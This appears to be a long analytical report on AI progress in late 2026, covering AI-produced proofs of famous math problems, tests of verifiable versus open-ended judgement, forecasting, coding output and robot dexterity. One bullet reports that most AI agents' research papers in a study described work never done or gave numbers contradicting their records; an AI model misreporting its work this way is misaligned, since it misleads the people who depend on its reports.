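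AI models can also judge mathematical arguments that no proof assistant has checked. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Readers using AI models sent Vakil reports of problems in the proof within about eight hours.

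Mathematicians' comments on the proofs give some support to each side. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's new Navier–Stokes proof, made with heavy use of AI, follows "one of the expected paths". It builds an approximate solution numerically and then proves that an exact one lies nearby. Tao (2026) explained in September that the pair's earlier result on related fluid equations extended a method developed by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In these cases people supplied the strategy. By contrast, Aaronson (2026) refers in *The Mathocalypse* to "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the October papers, though he wrote that within days of the release, when hardly anyone could have studied them all.

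Opinion on the Riemann proof is less settled. On a first look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory, which fits the view that the machine combines existing theories on a scale no person could manage. Alpöge's account of the √X chain sounds more like a new concept, but he works for the company that made Claude. One good test will be whether number theorists can extract the idea and use it on other problems. Aaronson expects people to take years to distill the proof, so we may not know for some time. Alpöge suspects that most of the proof's length is unnecessary.

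The 91% of October problems without a published result are only weak evidence against the AI, because people had failed to solve these problems too and the share depends on who chooses them. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. But a low success rate raises the suspicion that AI solves only the problems that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, over three decades, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same methods to work on "anything you can definitely test". Marcus draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the proof, but agrees that the success depends on being able to test the answers.

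The forecast that abstract mathematics would resist automation for a long time was wrong. It is still possible that machines can combine and extend theories superbly but cannot found a new one. Few human mathematicians have founded a theory either, so this limit would leave only a small part of mathematicians' work beyond the reach of machines.

### What is still open

The other half of the Yang–Mills prize problem, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December. Aaronson calls it the "Final Boss" now that the Riemann hypothesis has been settled. Mowshowitz quotes a report that bettors gave it a better than 50% chance of being settled before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier, and considers the jump an overreaction. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow,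 in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), sees no good approach and doesn't expect a proof "by man or machine" in his lifetime.

It is also unclear whether machines can choose which questions to ask. OpenAI's model worked on problems it was given, and Alpöge picked the Riemann hypothesis and the simplified problem that led to it. The choice matters because mathematicians often value a problem mainly for the methods people invent while trying to solve it. Tao (2026) gave the Navier–Stokes problem as an example, days before OpenAI announced its solution. He wrote that an answer would hardly change weather forecasting, and that a solution produced mainly by AI might spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

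*After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the rules of chess define what counts as winning, while mathematicians keep deciding what is worth proving. The proof checker Lean can't help with that decision, since it accepts any correct proof, even of a pointless theorem.

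## Does open-ended judgement hold out?

Choosing which theorems are worth proving, running a research project and advising a client whether to sue are all open-ended tasks. On 10 November 2026, two groups published very different expectations for this kind of work, though both think AI will keep improving quickly.

### Two expectations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. A research strategy may take months to fail, and judging it requires knowledge of the field that nobody has written into a test. Narayanan objected to Moravec's paradox on similar grounds, arguing that reasoning is easy for machines only where the rules are complete. On this view, a model can get much better at proofs without getting much better at choosing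 hypotheses or noticing that a project has failed.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They don't regard that delay as fixed, and want researchers to work out how to make trials faster. This reasoning doesn't give a date for the transformation, but Narayanan and Kapoor had estimated that it would take decades in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, because companies must first turn a new method into products, and customers must then reorganise their work around them.

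The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to replace the best AI researchers first and other office workers soon afterwards. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call an AI system a superhuman AI researcher if a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They all think such a system will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

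Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, but considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much speed-up by November. They then extended several trends.

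| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software speed-up per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
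| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes feedback, in which AI researchers speed up the work that produces better AI researchers. Suppose an advance takes a year and doubles the speed of research. The next advance of the same size takes six months and the one after that three, so any number of them fit into two years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation of this kind from METR's estimate gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. The feedback weakens if ideas get harder to find, or if progress comes to depend on something AI can't speed up, such as the supply of chips. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential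 RSI in 2027*, METR observed no such bottleneck and no strongly diminishing returns.

The dates in the table are less independent than they look, because most of the methods use METR's estimate or figures that AI companies report about themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR cautions that much of it had several plausible interpretations. When a result had less than a 4% chance under their model, Lifland and colleagues mostly looked for the error in the model, but the measurement could also be too high.

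### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how much AI systems can do alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time t:

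P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b ln t)))

Here a and b are numbers that METR fits to the agent's results. The 50% horizon is the t at which a equals b ln t, and a larger b means success falls faster as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post. A curve through those two points gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance on an eight-hour task. These are averages, and success varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and was inconsistent at the rest.

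METR (2026) reports that horizons in its original data doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They have since grown faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster's account of a wrong prediction, gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The forecaster had expected horizons to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026.

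METR warns that its readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The January 2026 version of its test had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the other 26 take.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a straight line on METR's chart doesn't mean that ability grew steadily.

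A more serious doubt is that the tasks come with complete instructions and results that a program can score. The people METR times know no more about the project than a new employee would, so they are slower than someone who works on it every day. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

Records from inside AI companies also suggest shorter horizons on real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That would put their 50% horizon on this work at a few hours at most, whereas Opus 4.6 had reached about twelve hours on METR's tasks nine months earlier. Results also varied by type of work, with the agents failing 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs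 trained models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at 80% success, the horizon implied by a model's benchmark scores is 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If the benchmarks suggested 33 hours, OpenAI's researchers could rely on the model for tasks of about one hour. These ratios depend on how Naam converts benchmark scores to horizons, and researchers may give agents an unusual selection of tasks.

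The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite one would. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will be three times as fast a year later. This method avoids having to define a long task, but AI could speed up programmers' work without being able to replace them.

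### Paid work

Two tests from 2025 used the kind of work people are paid to do, and GPT-5 took both. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI had experienced professionals from 44 occupations write tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supply the files needed. Other professionals compared GPT-5's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and rated it as good or better in 38.8% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

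*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collected 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. They accepted 1.7% of GPT-5's projects and 2.5% of the best agent's. Part of the gap between the two tests comes from project length, since the typical freelance project had taken a person more than eleven hours. Many of the projects also required three-dimensional models or video, so a failure could reflect poor vision or unfamiliar software as much as poor judgement.

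In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six newer and much stronger models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, though two of them lead its index of AI capability. An employer's standard is stricter than a comparison with one other piece of work, because an employee's report has to be usable without someone redoing it.

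### Choosing what to study

Research depends heavily on judgement, because someone has to choose which question to answer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to isolate the judgement involved in choosing experiments. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. 24 recruited experts did the same. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, meaning it needed about 43% as much experimental computing for the same result. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would put the best model of that month at roughly a quarter of the expert level.

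Models do much worse at judging proposals. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

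With only 92 pairs, chance can easily move a score by ten percentage points. The original 60% is therefore barely better than guessing, and the later decline may not be real. The gap between 60% and 77% is too large to attribute to chance. But the labels record which proposal experts preferred, and nobody knows how often the preferred one would have produced better research.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models' research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. A reader can find faults in a study's design by checking whether it fits the question, but whether the question was worth asking depends on what other people later do with the answer.

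Whole projects are harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded its work as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

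The agents completed all the engineering without help. They proposed directions much like those of the original research, but rejected them after trials on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times, and the reviews caught many of the faults that human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings. A lack of feedback can't explain this failure, since the agents had useful criticism but couldn't make good use of it.

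Two papers make a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have favoured their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped to run the study, also hold one of the two positions in dispute. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, and larger tests by other researchers have also gone badly for the agents:

- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents for 15 papers each, following up on work by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.
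- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains.
- Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

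METR has seen the same contrast in the strongest Claude models. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model it had tested had solved, but on a more open-ended research task the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.2, to be substantially better at verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

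### Forecasting, where the answer comes late

Forecasting challenges the claim that slow feedback protects a task from automation. Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems estimate the probability of future events, such as an election result. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had won (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

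A forecaster has to weigh patchy evidence and may wait months for the answer. But the question's writer sets a deadline and defines what will settle it, so the forecast can be graded precisely. Developers can avoid the wait by giving a model an old question, showing it only news from before the answer was known, and grading its forecast immediately.

Developers can grade a model's forecasts against past events because a forecast rarely changes the event. Business strategy has plenty of past cases too, but the records show only what happened under the strategy the company chose. A developer who wants to grade a different strategy has to guess how it would have affected customers and competitors. If that explains the difference between forecasting and strategy, slow feedback holds AI back mainly where a decision changes the outcome and nobody can test the alternatives.

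### Why the results disagree

All of these tests involve some kind of judgement, but the best models beat experts on one and fail completely on another. The table sorts the tests by what the model has to do and what determines its score.

| Test | What the model has to do | What decides the score | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Choose experiments towards a set goal, seeing each result | Progress for the computing used | Ahead |
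| Metaculus | Put a probability on a precisely worded question | The event | Level |
| GDPval | Produce one document from a full brief | Professionals comparing two results | Behind in mid-2025, ahead by December |
| TASTE | Pick the better of two proposals, with no experiments | Experts' preferences | Behind |
| Remote Labor Index | Deliver a complete freelance project | Whether a client would accept it | Far behind in 2025 |
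| Research projects by Kirgis and colleagues | Turn a question into a publishable paper | Researchers who had spent months on it | Far behind |

TasteVal and *TASTE* are both presented as measures of research taste. In TasteVal, a model can be wrong about an experiment, see the result and choose a better one, whereas in *TASTE* it gets only one guess. Success in TasteVal therefore shows that a model learns efficiently from experiments. People can often arrange experiments in AI research, but seldom in law or politics.

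People notice faults that a program ignores, so an agent's score depends on who or what grades it. METR's comparison of automatic and holistic scoring changed the grading but kept the same kind of task, and the agents scored lower under holistic scoring. The size of the drop depends on how demanding the human graders are, so no single number can convert a benchmark score into usefulness at work.

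Missing context explains some of the rest. An employee knows what the client rejected last year and whom to ask, while a model has only the files it receives. Companies can fix part of this by giving agents access to old messages and documents, so these failures may disappear even if models don't improve. But the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had access to the whole internet and plenty of time, and their failures look more like poor judgement.

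AI can sometimes complete long, messy tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed help once, when it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The work took many steps on real websites, but the goal was clear and the agent could check whether it had reached it.

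There is good evidence for a gap between checkable and open-ended work. It is less clear whether the gap is growing, as Kapoor and colleagues believe it is, because showing growth requires scores from successive generations of models on the same open-ended test. Forecasting and GDPval scores rose quickly, while *TASTE* scores may have fallen. Many of the hardest tests have only one round of results. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly with newer models, which should help to settle whether the gap is growing.

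### More code, few more releases

Programmers have adopted AI faster than most workers, so their output offers an early test of whether institutions set the pace of automation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the company did not later undo a larger share of them. The increase doesn't seem to have come at the expense of quality, at least not in ways that force a company to reverse a change.

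Looking further along the process, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A simple model shows how both figures can be right. If coding makes up a share c of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, releases speed up by a factor of

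1 / ((1 − c) + c / 2.8)

This equals 1.3 when c is about 36%. The other 64% would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and getting people to agree, much of which is open-ended. As with radiologists and image reading, even instant coding would then speed up releases by only about 56%. The model is rough. Some of the extra coding activity may come from developers splitting their work into smaller changes, and companies can reorganise the slow steps once they notice them.

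These findings fit Kapoor and colleagues' view, but Lifland and colleagues have a reasonable answer. They regard making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. METR's estimate is of overall progress, so it already allows for any reviews, meetings and slow experiments that delay Anthropic. An AI company may also have fewer such delays than a firm that has to win customers for an app. Much depends on where the true figure falls in METR's wide range. At the low end, Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.3-fold from all causes, about as much as AI has sped up software releases.

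## Is human-level dexterity decades away?

Unlike writing code or forecasting elections, buttoning a shirt is a physical task. Roboticists disagree about whether machines will match people at such tasks within a few years or only after several decades, and much of the disagreement is about touch.

### What a hand does

A person unlocking a door uses sight mainly to find the lock. Then the fingers block the view, and the person relies on touch. The tip of the key scrapes across the metal until it drops into the slot. If the key jams, the person feels which side is pressing, changes the angle slightly and pushes again. As the lock resists turning, the key starts to twist between finger and thumb, and the person has to grip it tighter.

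Suppose a finger and thumb hold a glass of water that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams). Friction on each side can support at most μN, where N is the force of the squeeze and μ measures how well the surfaces grip. The glass stays up if 2μN is at least 3. If μ is 0.5, N must be at least 3 newtons, but if the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, N must be at least 7.5. People can't see μ, so they guess it from the look of the material, then squeeze harder when nerve endings in their fingertips detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. With a paper cup, they also have to avoid squeezing too hard.

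Cloth is harder still because it changes shape whenever someone pulls it. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, points out in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* that a towel has no single correct place to grasp and that a slight slip of a finger can make it bunch up or fall. Cables, glassware and human tissue are also hard for robots to sense or model, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *The Developments and Challenges towards Dexterous and Embodied Robotic Manipulation*. Most research uses two-fingered grippers, which touch an object at few points and can't rotate it within the hand.

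Handling objects often requires more precision than driving or walking. A car that drifts five centimetres usually stays in its lane, and a walking robot can often correct a slightly misplaced foot with its next step, but a key that is two millimetres off doesn't go into the lock. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) writes that an error of less than a millimetre can determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. This is why simulation works well for training robots to fly, walk or do backflips but is unreliable for training them to handle objects. Friction depends on microscopic features of a surface, and small errors in modelling those features produce a simulation that looks right but is physically wrong.

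### Brooks's case against learning from video

Companies such as Figure and Tesla want humanoid robots to take over manual jobs without changes to the workplace. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks dismissed as fantasy the idea that this would happen "any time within decades". Brooks has built robots since the 1970s, and his companies' products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

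He starts with three cases in which learning from large amounts of data succeeded. In each, he argues, engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered, and they could do so because people had already found ways to record it.

| Kind of data | How people already recorded it | How engineers prepare it for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Telephony and sound recording | Cut it into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split these into frequency bands |
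| Images | Cameras | Arrange the pixels in a grid and use a network that detects the same pattern anywhere in it |
| Language | Writing | Split it into some 50,000 word pieces and turn each into a list of numbers |
| Touch | No established method | Unknown |

Telephone engineers can check whether a compressed signal still contains the words by seeing if a listener understands them. Nobody can run that test on touch, because no technology can record a touch and replay it to someone else.

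Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 low-threshold mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. In a Swedish experiment he describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match, fumbled with the one she finally got, and took four times as long.

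Video of people at work omits all this. Two films of a hand holding a glass can look identical even if one hand squeezes twice as hard. Steering a robot by remote control adds little, since the operator gets at most crude information about force. Brooks concludes that companies training robots on video are collecting the wrong data, and he suspects they are also teaching them the wrong thing. Their models go straight from current sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

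He forecasts that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He expects plenty of "humanoids" in fifteen years, but thinks the word will have changed its meaning. He expects many to have wheels instead of legs, between one and three arms, and grippers or suction cups instead of hands, with different models doing different jobs.

The match experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that dexterity requires touch. The woman did light the match with numbed fingertips, even though she had relied on them all her life. A machine that never had touch might learn to use other cues. One of Brooks's readers raised the case of a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that sight doesn't help anyone pick out an object in a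 pocket they can't see into. His reply is a good answer for work done by feel, but in many manual tasks people can see what they are handling.

Brooks also admits that language models became fluent without the experience of the physical world that he and most other researchers had expected them to need. Something similar could happen with touch, but language models had an enormous amount of writing about the world to learn from, and there is no comparable record of things like how hard people squeeze a glass.

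His dates are less well supported than his argument about data. He bases them on his own rule of thumb for how long robots take to get from the laboratory to profitable use. In his argument about data, he identifies something robots lack but doesn't show how long it will take to supply.

### A hundred thousand years of data

Goldberg reaches a similar conclusion by comparing amounts of training data. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The order of magnitude is plausible for text, since someone reading 200 words a minute, day and night, would read about 105 million words a year and need about 95,000 years to read ten trillion. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced the movement. In 2025, the largest such dataset collected by remote control contained about one year of data and had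 taken a little less than a year to collect. At that rate, matching the large model's training data would take about 100,000 years.

In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says that capable humanoids won't arrive within two, five or even ten years. He stresses that eight hours of controlling a robot remotely yield only eight hours of data. But developers can hire more operators, and some have found faster ways to collect it. In *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026), Fox reports that more than 90,000 people a week contribute to Index, Figure's dataset of human activity, which grows by about 35 minutes of data every second.

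| Source of data | Years of data added per year | Time to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest remote-control dataset in 2025 | About 1 | 100,000 years |
| Package-sorting robots at Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded | 5.5 | 18,000 years |
| Figure's Index | 2,100 | 48 years |
| 10,000 operators working eight hours every day (hypothetical) | 3,300 | 30 years |

The last two rows show how much the 100,000-year figure depends on spending. They don't close the gap by themselves, because an hour of data can be of very little use. Index records people, whose hands differ from a robot's, and it doesn't include motor commands. Goldberg notes that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but that nobody can reliably recover precise finger movements from it.

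Some direct evidence shows that the form of the data matters. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of research up to early November 2026, cites a project in which 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves produced a better robot model than 200 times as many hours of web video. In another project, adding too much human data relative to robot data made the results worse. Both findings support Brooks's view that more data can't fully compensate for missing information, though they also suggest that a much smaller dataset of the right kind could be enough.

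Nobody knows how much data a robot needs to match human dexterity. Goldberg expects it to need more than a language model does. Children learn to button their coats within a few years, though the evolutionary account suggests they start with an advantage no robot has.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, then letting them collect data on the job. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. He expects that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, so he disagrees with the optimists mainly about when.

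### How robot foundation models learn

Many researchers in robot learning think that broad training can replace most of the data for each task. To train a robot foundation model, developers record demonstrations in which each moment t has an observation oₜ (camera images and the positions of the joints) and an action aₜ (the movement the demonstrator chose). The model f receives the observation and an instruction l, such as "fold the towel", and predicts the action. In a simple version, training adjusts the model to minimise

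Σ ‖f(oₜ, l) − aₜ‖²

which is the total squared difference between its movements and the demonstrator's. Developers do this first with demonstrations of many different tasks. Some start with a model that has already learned from images and text, so that it can recognise a towel before it has ever moved an arm. They then fine-tune the model on the task they want.

Pretraining can reduce the data a robot needs to learn a new task, because different tasks use some of the same skills. Folding a towel and clearing a table both involve reaching, closing the fingers at the right moment and trying again after missing. A robot that has learned these skills from hundreds of tasks only has to learn what is new about the next one.

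A robot that learns by imitation sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, because skilled demonstrators rarely make them. If its hand drifts a little, the next observation is slightly unfamiliar, so its next movement is worse and the error grows. More demonstrations only partly fix this. Practice on the robot itself can help, because reinforcement learning also strengthens successful recoveries. If the hand has touch sensors, practice records the forces and slips that video lacks. Practice is slow, but it is a possible way around Brooks's objection.

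In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of dexterity, because a cleaning robot meets different objects in different places in every home. If that is right, more varied training data would help robots more than a better sense of touch.

The Toyota Research Institute compared fine-tuned and single-task models, as mentioned earlier, to test what pretraining adds. Its paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), describes models pretrained on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations. The institute's own demonstrations covered more than 500 tasks. The tests included coring an apple and fitting a rotor to a bicycle, and the comparisons on real robots were blind.

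The fine-tuned models needed fewer demonstrations to match the single-task ones, and their overall advantage was larger in unfamiliar conditions. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 under altered ones. It was clearly worse on one task in each set of conditions. The robot did not move in 89 of 200 trials when it had to turn a cup upside down.

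Pretraining didn't remove the need for task data. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model did not clearly beat the single-task model in any of eight comparisons on real robots, and it was clearly worse in three. The tests could also miss sizeable differences, because with 50 real trials per task, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The researchers designed the tasks to be hard enough that success would be close to 50%, so the success rates are a poor guide to how well robots would do at ordinary work.

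### Helix 2.5 in thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested a humanoid robot on three tasks in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. The robot had learned the tasks elsewhere, and Figure did no training in the test homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot completed 56% of its tasks with the company's new model, Helix 2.5. A version with the same task-specific training but no pretraining on Index completed 9%. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (极客公园, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the results by task.

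| Task | Requirement for success | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows in place, duvet straight and covering the bed | 94 (67%) |

A trial also counted as a failure if the robot ran out of time or a person had to step in for safety. These strict rules make the robot look worse at single actions than it is. If each of 14 toys is equally hard and the attempts are independent, a 40% chance of collecting them all implies a success rate of about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives about 89% per towel.

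爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind and that no single test task made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data. Figure can therefore fairly say that the model learned something general from human behaviour, though 1.9% of a very large dataset may still include many examples of a task.

Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. His company's robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, which would mean a 96% chance of folding four in a row. The tests are too different to compare directly, since Sunday counted one garment at a time. Nikolai Ensslen, another robot developer, said the 183 failures proved that imitation can't generalise at all, but the system's improvement from 9% to 56% shows that it learned something transferable.

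Figure also claims that progress is predictable. It trained models on one, two, four and eight times as much human data, and each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. The first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. But a small reduction in this error could mean a large or a negligible increase in the number of beds the robot finishes. The household trials compared only two models, one with the human data and one without, which isn't enough to forecast when 56% will become 99%.

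The result matters most for Brooks's doubt that recordings of people can teach robots useful handling. Figure's *Project Go-Big* had earlier described a robot that learned from human video alone, but it learned to navigate cluttered rooms, not to handle objects. Helix 2.5 grasps and folds unfamiliar things in unfamiliar homes, and human recordings account for most of its success. This counts against the broad claim that such data are useless for manual work.

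It does little to weaken Brooks's narrower claim about fine touch. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, who devised the household challenges described earlier, on why towels suit today's robots. Folding them takes little force at the wrist, a hand that only opens and closes is enough, and the robot can check its grasp by sight. Holson guesses from videos that robots trained by demonstration are precise to within one to three centimetres, which is good enough for towels and toys. A shirt button is about one centimetre wide, so a robot with that precision could miss it completely.

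### Better hands and the missing standard for touch

Since Brooks wrote his essay, robot makers have added touch sensors. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a Figure robot with cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams. In demonstrations it unscrewed a bottle cap, took a single pill from a box and pushed five millilitres out of a syringe. These tasks are closer than folding towels to what Brooks had in mind, but without a success rate, the demonstrations show only that the robot managed each task at least once.

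Robot hands have also become much cheaper. Pei contrasts the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which costs more than $100,000, with a newer hand that has 22 independently driven joints and costs about $6,500. Simpler hands sell for under $1,000. Market trackers put shipments at about 19,000 in 2025 and forecast 70,000 for 2026. Xiaomi compared hands across 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 driven joints gripped stably 15–38% more often than hands with 6 to 15. Going beyond 23 joints helped little. If this manufacturer's study is right, the number of joints is no longer the main obstacle.

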